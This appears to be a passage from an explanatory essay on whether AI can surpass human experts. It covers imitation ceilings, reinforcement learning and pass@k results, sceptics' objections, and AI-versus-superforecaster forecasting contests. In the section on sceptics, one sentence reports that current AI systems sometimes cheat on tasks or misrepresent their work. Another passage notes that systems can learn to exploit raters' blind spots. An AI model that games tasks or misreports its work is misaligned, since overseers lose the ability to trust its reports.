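These figures don't mean that a computer thinks ten million times faster than a person. Each neuron has thousands of connections, billions of neurons work at once, and one firing is not equivalent to one processor cycle. Current language models write perhaps tens of times faster than a person types, a large advantage but far smaller than the ratio of the hardware speeds.

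It is also unclear how much speed improves the quality of thought. Chalmers did not count extra speed as extra intelligence, but he argued that it could have much the same effect. He imagined a being that could achieve in one second what the Manhattan Project's hundreds of geniuses achieved in five years. Such a being would have to work about 158 million times as fast as one person, and faster still to do the work of hundreds. But much of the project was building reactors and separating isotopes, which faster thinking would have sped up only a little.

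A mediocre mathematician with a thousand years might never have the idea that a great one has in an afternoon. Extra attempts help when there is a way to identify the good ones, as when a computer can check proofs. Otherwise, a faster system mostly produces more unsorted attempts.

Copying and memory may matter more than speed. Each human expert has to learn a field from the beginning, and most of that knowledge is lost when the expert dies. One trained model can hold some knowledge of nearly every field, and every copy starts with all of it. This is a good reason to expect machines to have wider knowledge than any person, but a weaker reason to expect deeper insight within one field.

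### How wide is the human range?

A popular argument holds that the gap between an ordinary person and Einstein is tiny on the full scale of possible intelligence, which also includes mice and minds far beyond ours. On this view, a machine that had climbed from mouse to ordinary person would pass Einstein almost immediately. The writer Scott Alexander, in *Where the Falling Einstein Meets the Rising Mouse*, says he found this argument very convincing when he first heard it. He then looked at data collected by Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts and found evidence against it.

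AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) estimates that AI took about 49 years to go from the level of a human beginner to superhuman play. The group published similar estimates in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) and *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020). AI Impacts (2020) also examined ImageNet, a test of labelling photographs.

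| Task | Time to cross the human range | Progress after that |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | About 49 years | About 11 years to the highest level recorded by 2020 |
| Go | More than 30 years | 3 years to the highest level recorded by 2020 |
| Draughts | About 38 years | 13 years to perfect play |
| Labelling photographs | 3 years, from an untrained to a trained person's level | Not compared |

The human range in chess is wide if we measure it by results. Ratings run from about 800 for a beginner to a record of 2,882. Under the standard rating formula, that gap means the beginner can expect to score about one point in 160,000 games.

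However, a beginner has barely learned the game, and an employer choosing between AI and a professional cares about a much smaller range of ability. DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat a professional Go player for the first time in October 2015 and the world's top-ranked player in May 2017. Go programs had spent decades progressing slowly through the amateur ranks, but the step from ordinary professional to beyond the champion took less than two years. So Chalmers's "small" extension may be small when measured from expert level but rather large when measured from the level of the average untrained person.

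The times also depend on how fast computers improved and how many people worked on the problem. The essay *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* makes a related objection to Bostrom, that even if the range of human ability is narrow, this doesn't show how long AI will take to cross it. The games are therefore poor evidence that AI will pass human experts in days, but they are much better evidence that nothing special happens at the level of the champion, because in each game the programs kept improving after they reached it.

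Draughts has a true ceiling, since nobody can improve on perfect play against a perfect opponent. That ceiling is above the best human, but perhaps not far above in practice. Marion Tinsley, the greatest human player, lost only a handful of games in about forty years, so even a perfect opponent could not have beaten him often. If a task leaves little room for improvement, the best people may come close to its limit. But the task sets that limit, and it would be a coincidence if many different tasks had limits at human level.

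Games are also unusual in that they have fixed rules and clear winners, and a program can play itself millions of times. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* describes how AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games, made a lifetime's worth of improvement in days. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor contrast self-play with self-driving cars, which also improved by learning from their own experience. The cars took more than two decades, because a car that makes mistakes on a real road can kill people. Most professional work seems to lie somewhere between games and driving.

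### Should we compare AI with people who use AI?

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the usual picture in which species sit on a line in order of intelligence, with future AI far beyond humans. They argue that nobody has defined intelligence well enough to compare species at all, let alone rank them on one scale.

They prefer to talk about power, meaning the ability to change one's environment. People today have much the same bodies and brains as their distant ancestors, but better knowledge and tools let them alter the planet's climate. Compared with people before technology, modern humans are already "superintelligent". Biology therefore doesn't fix the limits of human ability, and AI is one more tool that raises them.

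Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI should be compared with people who use AI, and they see no useful sense in which it is more intelligent than those people. They accept that a human partner adds almost nothing to a chess program, but they attribute this mainly to speed, which they consider irrelevant to most work. Where speed does matter, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, people build narrow automatic tools for the fast part and keep control of the whole. In many other fields, Narayanan and Kapoor expect human performance to be close to the limit set by irreducible error, which is the error due to chance.

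Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably increase indefinitely, but they deny that AI will leave people who use it far behind.

In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Alexander and his colleagues address the question of a single scale by borrowing from a half-joking 2017 paper by Garfinkel and colleagues, which uses the same style of argument to argue that no machine could ever be larger than a person. There is no good general answer to whether a snake 40 feet long and 6 inches wide is larger than a human, or whether a person standing on a train is larger than the train, but a jumbo jet is still larger than a person.

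The joke works because a jumbo jet is longer, wider, taller and heavier than a person, so nobody has to decide how much each dimension counts. Likewise, if an AI system greatly exceeded the best people in every field, nobody would have to decide how much each field counts, so superintelligence defined field by field doesn't need a single scale. A system that excels in some fields and fails in others is more like the snake, and Narayanan and Kapoor have a point about such systems.

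The lack of a scale is a bigger problem for Chalmers's argument, because "10% more intelligent" then has no clear meaning. Muehlhauser (2012) tries to solve this by defining intelligence as the ability to achieve one's preferences across many domains, relative to the resources used. This avoids measuring machines by human tests, but someone still has to decide how much each domain counts. Chalmers has a better solution, which doesn't rely on general intelligence. His argument still works if one ability, such as programming, can improve itself and other abilities rise with it. But the uneven abilities of current models cast doubt on whether they would rise together.

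Comparing AI with AI-equipped people has a different problem, which is that AI can never beat a person who knows when to accept its answers, even if that person adds nothing. A more useful test is whether the results get worse without the person. In chess they hardly change, and nobody has tried the test on the Riemann hypothesis. People might still have good reasons to keep authority over a system that didn't need their help, but that is a separate question from who is more able.

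Alexander and his colleagues also argue that there is no such thing as "the human level". The most skilled person in a city of a million will usually beat the most skilled person in a village of 100. If a talent follows a normal curve, the best of 100 people is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above average, the best of a million about 4.9, and the best of eight billion about 6.4. A larger population would probably have produced someone better still, so they suggest that treating the current champion as the limit is like seeing that the fastest human runs at 25 miles per hour and concluding that this is the speed of light.

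They add that human brains evolved on the African savanna, where nothing selected for the best possible forecasts, so it would be odd if people had reached the limit of forecasting ability. Chalmers made much the same argument about intelligence in general. This is a strong argument against a human-level ceiling in every field, but it can't rule one out in a particular field where little improvement is possible.

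The extension premise therefore still stands as a claim about what is possible. Neither physics nor the history of games suggests a barrier just above the level of the best people, and Narayanan and Kapoor's objections mostly concern what we should compare AI with. The premise's "soon after" is less certain, because progress could be slow in fields where experience is hard to acquire. The amplification premise has weaker support. It needs something like the proportionality thesis, for which Chalmers offered only plausible examples, and he was disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries focused on it.

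### What research on expertise implies

We can argue in general that machines could surpass people without knowing how they would do it in medicine or law. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala (2016) approaches this question by asking how human experts become good at their jobs. He treats intelligence as the ability to learn, from few observations, which actions will achieve one's goals.

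Much of the research he reviews finds that experts depend on mental representations, patterns that let them recognise a situation and know what to expect. One fire-service lieutenant was fighting what seemed to be a kitchen fire, but water had little effect on the flames, and the room was too hot and too quiet for a fire of that kind. He ordered his crew out because something felt wrong, and the floor collapsed as soon as they had left. The main fire was in a basement he didn't know existed. He couldn't explain his decision at the time and first put it down to extrasensory perception.

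People build such patterns through practice, provided they find out how well they are doing. In a list by the psychologist James Shanteau that Sotala reproduces, weather forecasters, chess masters, accountants and mathematicians perform well, whereas stock brokers, parole officers, psychiatrists and intelligence analysts perform badly. Weather forecasters make the same kind of prediction every day and soon learn whether they were right. Intelligence analysts face a new kind of case each time and may never find out whether their judgment was right.

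Feedback is useless if there is nothing to learn. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded that intuition can be trusted only where stable regularities connect what the expert sees to what happens next. They thought individual stock prices and long-term political events had practically no such regularities.

But a field can look random to one observer and predictable to another. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork until meteorologists had a good theory. Sotala cites research in which software judged people's personalities from their Facebook "likes" slightly more accurately than their friends did. Some fields in which experts do badly may therefore contain patterns too faint for a person to learn in one career, and machines with more data would have an advantage there.

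Human imagination is another limit, and it has little to do with speed. Klein found that people's mental simulations tend to involve about three causes and six steps. One professor used just inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange to predict, fairly accurately, how Poland's economy would respond to capitalism. He overestimated how quickly unemployment would rise, probably because the government was more reluctant to close failing plants than it had claimed. A computer model can include thousands of variables, so it could account for that reluctance and many other factors. This counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's emphasis on speed, though Sotala warns that human working memory isn't like computer memory and that better simulations may need better software as well as more hardware.

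Prediction also gets harder very quickly as one looks further ahead. If the errors in a forecast double every day, measurements a thousand times more precise extend the useful forecast by only about ten days. Sotala accepts that such limits are real but sees no reason to think that people are close to them. In his 2016 abstract, he added that the limits hardly seemed to restrict AI in practice, and that AI might become a dominant actor within days or weeks. In the revised abstract, he drops both claims and says only that AI could substantially improve on human intelligence, which is about as much as the research on expertise can support.

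The same research suggests that it will be hardest for machines to surpass human experts in fields where nobody records whether past decisions were right. More computing power doesn't help much there, because a machine may have little to learn from except the experts' own judgements.

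## Can a system trained on human work surpass the people who produced it?

When a model learns only from experts' work, nothing in its training seems to reward it for doing better than the experts. It is trained to predict what they would write, including their mistakes, and a brilliant answer that no expert would have given counts as a prediction error. If this alone determines a model's ability, more text and larger models will bring AI closer to expert level but never past it.

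### The imitation ceiling

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, prove an exact version of this argument. Suppose k experts answer the same questions equally often, and fᵢ(y|x) is the probability that expert i gives answer y to question x. The model that predicts their answers best is simply their average:

f(y|x) = [f₁(y|x) + … + fₖ(y|x)] / k.

The expected score of a model that copies several experts is the average of their scores, which can't exceed the best expert's score. If one doctor is right 90% of the time and another 70%, a model that copies each equally often is right 80% of the time.

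The argument has a gap, because human text also records what people learned by observation. A chemistry paper, for example, reports a result that the chemist learned by running an experiment. A model that could predict those words perfectly would know more chemistry than the author. Perfect prediction of human text would therefore take far more than human ability. Real models fall well short of perfect prediction, so this shows only that the training target isn't capped at human level, not that training gets past that level in practice.

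The proof also assumes that the model answers by drawing at random from the experts' average, and developers can easily change that.

### Averaging out mistakes

A setting called temperature controls how strongly a model favours its most probable answer. At temperature 1, it picks each answer with its predicted probability. Near 0, it almost always picks the most probable one, which amounts to taking a majority vote among the experts.

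Suppose a chess position has one good move. Each player finds it 40% of the time and plays each of six bad moves 10% of the time. At temperature 1, a model trained on these players also finds the good move 40% of the time. Near temperature 0, it plays the good move every time. But if the players all make the same tempting mistake 60% of the time, the model near temperature 0 makes that mistake every time. Lowering the temperature therefore removes mistakes that differ from player to player but makes shared mistakes more frequent.

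Zhang and colleagues tested this with games from the chess site Lichess. They trained three models, each only on games by players rated up to a certain level: 1000, 1300 or 1500. The training data consisted of the moves, written as text, and the results, with no rules or pictures of the board. Each model then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three strengths.

At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 reached a rating of about 1500, well above anyone in their training data. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions, probably those where a weak player tends to blunder.

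The researchers' explanation is that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but the same is not true of 1500-rated and 2000-rated players. Consistent with this, the moves in common positions varied less as the rating cap rose. Three models are too few to establish the explanation, but if it is right, voting helps least with strong players, because they mostly share their remaining mistakes. The researchers say the effect is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert.

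Voting can also combine specialists, which is probably more important for current AI. Suppose ten specialists take a test with four options per question. Each is always right in their own field and guesses in the other nine, so each scores 32.5% overall. In every field, the average of their answers gives the right answer a probability of 32.5% and each wrong answer 22.5%. A model that always picks the most probable answer therefore scores 100%. It beats every specialist on the whole test but only matches each one in their own field, so it would be expert-level AI with unusually wide knowledge.

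*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) calls this skill selection and notes that it works only if experts mostly write about what they know. It adds that a model could also combine knowledge from different experts to answer questions none of them could. But its framework leaves out the discovery of new skills, which superintelligence would presumably need.

### Learning without human examples

A system can avoid the limits of imitating people by learning from games against itself. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero (2017) learned Go this way, starting from random moves. Given a board position, its neural network suggested moves and estimated who would win. A search program used those suggestions to look ahead, and usually found a better move than the network's first guess. The training algorithm then adjusted the network to predict the search's move and the game's winner. The improved network made the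 next search better, and the cycle repeated. After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games out of 100 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol.

A system that learns Go only by playing itself uses no human moves, so human skill doesn't limit how good it can get. The rules of Go determine who wins, and self-play provides an opponent exactly as strong as the learner. Mathematics is the closest to Go in this respect because a proof checker can determine whether a proof is correct, but there is no opponent to supply problems of the right difficulty.

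### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards brings some of this to language models. Researchers have argued since 2025 about whether this training teaches a model anything new or only makes it more reliable at what it could already do.

Most of the argument turns on a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then

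pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

With one attempt, this measures reliability. With hundreds, it measures roughly which problems the model can solve at all. The two can move in opposite directions, as in this invented example with two problems:

| | Success on problem A | Success on problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 2% | 2% | 2% | 99% |
| After reinforcement learning | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

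*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better when given one attempt at each problem, but the original models caught up and overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, the original version of a model with 32 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) scored about 9 points higher than the trained version at 128 attempts. The original model could also solve almost every competition problem that the trained model could.

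The researchers concluded that the original model sets an upper bound on what this kind of training can achieve. But they found that distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's worked solutions, did extend the range of problems the model could solve.

One objection is that 256 attempts allow many lucky guesses. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted an attempt as a success only if the reasoning was correct too. By that measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model beat its original at every number of attempts up to 1,024. However, another AI model judged the reasoning, and people checked only a sample. Yue and colleagues had manually checked the original model's solutions to the 25 hardest school-level problems it solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of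 them. So luck explains part of the result on hard competition problems, but probably not all of it.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, blame the loss of diversity on training that goes on too long. Developers typically sample eight attempts per problem. If even one succeeds, the model's chance of solving the problem on a single attempt is probably around 1/8, so its chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) is already practically 100%. More training on that problem can't extend what the model solves, but it does make the model's answers less varied and hurts its performance on other problems. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training data, average pass@1 on two hard benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Early in training, the model became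 able to solve some problems that the original model had failed 256 times. The drop in the total hid these gains because the model lost the ability to solve even more problems.

The narrowing may also depend on the algorithm. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) reproduces the crossover for several models, but finds no crossover with evolution strategies, a method that tries random changes to the model itself and favours those that score well.

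The clearest case of a new ability comes from an artificial task. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small model from scratch, so they knew everything it had seen. It learned to shorten strings of letters by single steps, such as replacing "ae" with "c". They then gave it strings that it couldn't finish one step at a time within its length limit, and rewarded only a correct final letter. The model began to combine steps into valid shortcuts that nobody had shown it. Before this reward training, it had solved none of the 32 hardest test problems in 1,024 attempts each. Afterward, it reliably solved such problems within 16 attempts. The researchers found similar results with an ordinary language model that simplified logic circuits.

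These shortcuts consist of steps the model could already do, which seems to be the usual pattern. *Select and Improve* (2026) describes a model that could do each part of a problem separately. Reinforcement learning taught it to chain three to five parts, but only if its earlier training had included some two-part chains. *OMEGA* (2025) finds that accuracy stays near zero on most mathematics problems that need a new strategy.

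However, performing familiar steps more reliably can have large effects. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) describes how small failure rates compound over long chains of reasoning. If a solution has 100 steps and the model gets each right 90% of the time, it succeeds about once in 38,000 attempts, so the problem would nearly always look unsolvable in a test with 1,024 attempts. At 99% per step, the model succeeds 37% of the time, so in practice it can solve a new problem without having learned any new kind of step.

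Results from late 2026 still conflict on whether reinforcement learning lets models solve new problems. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 publicly released models with the versions they started from. Nearly all the improvement came from finishing within the length limit or being right more often. Problems newly within reach added at most 2.1 percentage points. Of 144 physics problems that only the trained models had solved, just 3.5% held up when Yang resampled the models or read the solutions. By contrast, *AuXSpec* (2026) reports gains in a model that writes formal specifications for programs. With 256 attempts, it solved 96.3% of problems, compared with 85.7% before reinforcement learning. It solved 33 problems that the earlier version could not, and failed on only one that the earlier version had solved.

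The models' starting points may explain the difference. All of Yang's models could already reason at length, often after distillation from a stronger model, so reinforcement learning had less to add. Writing specifications is also a more unusual task.

Studies of what happens inside the models don't settle the matter either. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) planted arithmetic mistakes in a small model's reasoning and tested how well they could detect the mistakes from its internal activity. Detection did not improve during training, but the model's accuracy rose by only 3.3 points, so there was little change to find. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were absent early in training and present by the end.

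These studies suggest that reinforcement learning mostly makes existing abilities reliable, and sometimes builds new ones out of familiar parts. This is weaker evidence for a human ceiling than it first appears, because the limit that Yue and colleagues describe is what the original model can do in hundreds of attempts, which need not match what people can do. If a model finds a better proof than any mathematician's once in a thousand attempts, training that only makes it do so reliably would still produce a superhuman mathematician.

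AI solved open problems in 2026, which shows that models first trained on human text can go beyond it in at least one field. Outsiders can't tell which kind of training made this possible, because most of the public experiments used models of 32 billion parameters or fewer and the companies have not published enough about their best models.

### Fields without a cheap check

No program can check whether a business strategy or a tax policy is right, and the people involved may never find out either, as in intelligence analysis. Whether AI surpasses experts in such fields depends partly on whether the skill it learns in fields with checkable answers carries over.

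Skill gained through practice carries over to neighbouring fields to some extent. Yang's models practised almost entirely on competition mathematics, but they also became more reliable at physics. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), a model that practised finding counterexamples to false theorems improved on standard mathematics tests, though part of the gain came from learning to present answers in the expected format. Physics and mathematics problems both have definite answers, so these results don't show whether the skill would carry over to fields without them.

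There is less evidence about open-ended work, and it is less encouraging. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compares training with a verifier against training with a reward model, which imitates human judges. Reward-model training on ordinary chat requests improved mathematics and programming nearly as much as verifier training on mathematics. But with a verifier, gains on open-ended requests soon levelled off, whatever the model practised on. The experiments used small models, short conversations and AI judges, so they provide little direct evidence about strategy or policy, but they do count against the hope that enough mathematics practice will produce good judgement everywhere.

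Reward models learn from human ratings, so, like imitation, they limit a system by human ability. The limit is what people can recognise as good, which is higher than what they can produce, since many readers can tell that one plan is better than another without being able to write either. But if the raters share a blind spot, the system learns to exploit it.

AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, learned from structures that laboratories had already measured, so its accuracy wasn't limited by how well biologists could guess a protein's shape. In areas of biology without such measurements, someone has to run new experiments, and testing a model's answer may take weeks, whereas a proof checker can test a mathematical proof in seconds.

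AI systems may be able to surpass human experts in research judgement, at least in AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites cases in which AI systems predicted better than human experts which research ideas would work. Researchers can test machine learning ideas fairly quickly, though, so past experiments supply many examples of ideas that worked or failed, a kind of record that historians and diplomats lack.

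### The supply of human data

People may not be able to supply enough material even for the imitation stage. Chan and colleagues report that the stock of internet text is on course to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress beyond 2028. Developers can pay experts to write demonstrations, but experts' time is expensive, and someone who is worse than the model at a task has little to teach it. Distillation has a similar limit because it requires a stronger model as the teacher, which the best model in the world doesn't have.

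Verifiable rewards get around the shortage of training data in mathematics and programming, because models can make their own data by attempting problems and keeping the solutions that are correct.

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, want to extend this approach to the real world. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that systems are running out of new things to learn from human data. They argue that human ratings also limit what systems can learn, since a system can't discover a strategy that its raters fail to appreciate. They propose systems that act over months or years and learn from measured consequences. For example, a health assistant could learn from its user's sleep and heart rate, without anyone rating its advice.

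This would remove the human limit in principle. Real-world results would still take as long to arrive, and measurements can mislead. For example, an assistant that learned only from its user's heart rate might discourage exercise because exercise raises it. The proposal looks strongest where results are frequent and hard to misread, and weakest in areas such as foreign policy.

### What the sceptics say is missing

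Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has long argued that language models are the wrong route to human-level intelligence. One of his arguments is, again, that small failure rates add up. If each word has a chance e of taking the answer off course, a text of n words stays correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. The formula is right if no mistake can be undone. But current models can detect a mistake and go back, or run a checker and try again, so an attempt lasting days can still end in a valid proof. The argument still partly applies to long tasks in which nothing reveals an error until the end.

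LeCun also argues that text contains too little about the physical world, and that a system needs to learn from something like video to predict the effects of its actions. That may well be true of robots, but it is a weaker objection to superintelligence as most people define it, because the definitions mostly leave out physical work.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for years that neural networks are unreliable, especially in situations unlike those they were trained on. In The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, he points to employers who boast of replacing staff with AI and then quietly rehire people. These cases show that some managers overestimated the technology, but they don't show how often this happens or whether it is becoming rarer. Chan and colleagues provide better evidence for his view, reporting that current systems sometimes cheat on tasks or misrepresent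 their work, and that GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete.

Research on reinforcement learning is evidence against the view that models will always be unreliable. Even on the most sceptical reading, this training makes models succeed more often at things they could already do. Yang found higher reliability on physics in all 16 models whose starting versions usually finished in time. Marcus could fairly answer that textbook physics is close to what the models were trained on.

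Another missing ability is continual learning, which means gaining lasting knowledge from experience on the job. The numbers set during a model's training normally stay fixed afterward, so it can read notes from earlier sessions, but its underlying skill doesn't change. In 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, gave this as one reason he thought AGI was about a decade away. Bostrom, whom The Week also quotes, compares current AI to a brilliant, well-educated recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job".

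AI systems achieved the results in mathematics without continual learning, since a mathematical problem usually comes with everything needed to solve it. Continual learning probably matters more in jobs that depend on knowing particular clients, colleagues and past failures, because people write down little of this knowledge. Notes are a partial substitute, but a system that relies on them can still make beginner's mistakes, like a new employee who has read a predecessor's files.

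Developers can also retrain a model every few months on what its copies have done, so that each copy learns from the work of all of them. But developers have to know which decisions were good, and in strategy or policy, finding that out may take years.

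## Are forecasting and persuasion capped near human level?

Even with perfect records of past decisions, no forecaster can predict the part of an outcome that depends on chance. If the best human forecasters can already predict nearly all of the rest, AI can match them but never clearly beat them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this in geopolitical forecasting and something similar in persuasion. Researchers have since compared AI with skilled people at both.

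### How chance limits a forecaster

Forecasting contests often measure error with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better.

Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.7, and a perfect forecaster says 0.7. The score is (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't. The expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, and no other forecast does better on average. In general, if the true probability is q and the forecast is p,

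expected score = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

If a forecaster gives probability p to an event whose true probability is q, the expected Brier score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), where lower is better. Skill can reduce only the first term, so q(1 − q) is the irreducible error. When q is 0.7, a perfect forecaster expects a score of 0.21, someone who says 0.6 expects 0.22, and someone who knows nothing and says 0.5 expects 0.25. The perfect forecaster's lead of 0.01 over the person who says 0.6 would take about 340 independent questions of this kind to reach two standard errors.

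However, the "true" probability depends on what the forecaster knows. Perhaps half of the events that seem to have a probability of 0.7 really have a probability of 0.95, and the other half 0.45. A forecaster who can tell them apart expects a score of about 0.15, well below the supposed minimum of 0.21. So error that looks irreducible may only reflect missing information.

### What Narayanan and Kapoor predicted

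In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not be able to "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They expect this to hold particularly when the humans work in teams, and especially when those teams use simple automated tools. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

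They admit it is unclear how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses. In forecasting, the weakness is poor calibration, where events given a 70% chance happen more or less often than 70% of the time. In persuasion, it is limited patience. This allowance makes the prediction harder to refute, because an AI win that came mostly from better calibration or more patience might not count against it.

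The prediction combines three claims: a ceiling exists, people are already near it, and any gain over human performance would be too small to matter. Hardly anyone disputes the first claim. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's blog, accepts that there is some barrier but says it could be close to the current best or "light-years beyond it".

### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a regularly updated test that compares AI with superforecasters. Its "dataset" questions are generated automatically from databases of figures such as share prices and economic statistics. Its "market" questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and often concern one-off events. As Epoch AI explains, the test adjusts Brier scores for difficulty and converts them to a scale on which 100 is perfect and 50 is an uninformed guess. Without the difficulty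 adjustment, the perfect forecaster in the example above would score only 54.

In April 2026, superforecasters led the best AI system by 80.3 to 75.8 on market questions, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026). Those scores correspond to Brier scores of about 0.039 and 0.059. (Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the comparison.)

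The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters by July. A test of equal accuracy gave a p-value of 0.41 for the best system, from Cassi AI, and values between 0.14 and 0.16 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions, which no AI had done before. Superforecasters still came first overall with a score of 69.3, according to *AI reaches human superforecaster range*, a post by Lightning Rod, whose own model came fourth with 67.7.

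A high p-value means only that the test didn't detect a difference, which is common when the sample is small. *The copier line* reports that the human baseline rests on 57 resolved market questions and 521 dataset questions. It gives the superforecasters' market score in August as 75.6, almost five points lower than in April, although they had made no new forecasts since 2024. The change must have come from the scoring or from questions that resolved late, and it is slightly larger than the lead superforecasters had held over AI.

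Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the 2024 superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. Superforecasters normally work in teams and revise often, and research by the Good Judgment Project found that teams consistently beat individuals. This objection matters because Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was particularly about teams. Good Judgment has invited the leading AI companies to a direct contest, but according to its *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, none had accepted.

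AI systems may also be copying the crowd. When researchers showed GPT-4.5 the market prices, its forecasts correlated with them at 0.994. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), self-published by a forecasting firm, examined 25 rounds of ForecastBench and found that the models contributed almost nothing beyond the price. Superforecasters contributed at least ten times as much in the one round with human data. That analysis predates the July results, and nobody has published a similar check on Cassi's system. A system can score well by copying a good market, but that score can't show whether anyone could beat the market.

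### The Metaculus tournaments

Metaculus, a forecasting website, has a group of selected experts called Pro Forecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026* lists the results of four quarterly contests between a team of Pro Forecasters and a team of the best bots. A negative score means the bots did worse.

| Quarter | Bots' score against the Pros | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
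| October to December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |

The bots showed no sign of catching up during that year. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) reported that the Pros were still ahead, but projected that AI would pass the site's wider community by April 2026 and the Pros by mid-2027.

On 5 September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. AI systems also came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The questions included whether an American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres, and the price of Brent crude oil. Jeffrey Liang, whose bot won, had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. It beat four startups that had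 raised over $15 million between them.

Luck plays a large part in such contests. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters* (2025) cites a simulation in which a noisy forecaster beat a perfect one 24% of the time over 50 questions. Three places in the top five are therefore better evidence than the win alone. But the human entrants were not necessarily the world's best, and *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI company, compares the results to exhibition matches. The cup also rewards forecasters who stay close to the right answer for longer, which favours a bot that can check the news all day.

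In prediction markets, forecasters compete against a crowd that has money at stake. Hindustan Times reports that one AI developer turned $35 into $1.94 million on the market Kalshi in seven months. At fair odds, up to one bettor in 55,000 could do this by luck, so a big market would probably have a few such winners anyway.

In August, Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* compared forecasters on a rough scale based on Metaculus scores. The aggregated crowd scored 25, the best AI 30, professional superforecasters 35, and the best team 40 to 50. By November, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* said that AI equalled or beat top humans on traditional questions. The experts Scott Alexander had consulted still thought AI was worse than the best superforecasters at conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash.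 A government choosing between policies needs answers to conditional questions more than predictions of who will win an election.

In *AI and Its Consequences*, critics of Narayanan and Kapoor gave a 60% chance that AI would meaningfully outperform most trained humans working without AI at geopolitical forecasting by the end of November 2026. The cup's results suggest that AI now beats most trained individuals, though many of the questions were not about geopolitics. But nobody has shown AI beating a good team of superforecasters who can discuss and update their forecasts, so the part of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that is harder to refute still stands.

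### How much room is there above the best forecasters?

If AI has matched top forecasters, both may be near the limit of possible accuracy, or AI may be on its way to surpassing them. A study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, described in Hindustan Times, found that superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead. This suggests that better forecasters can avoid many of the errors ordinary forecasters make.

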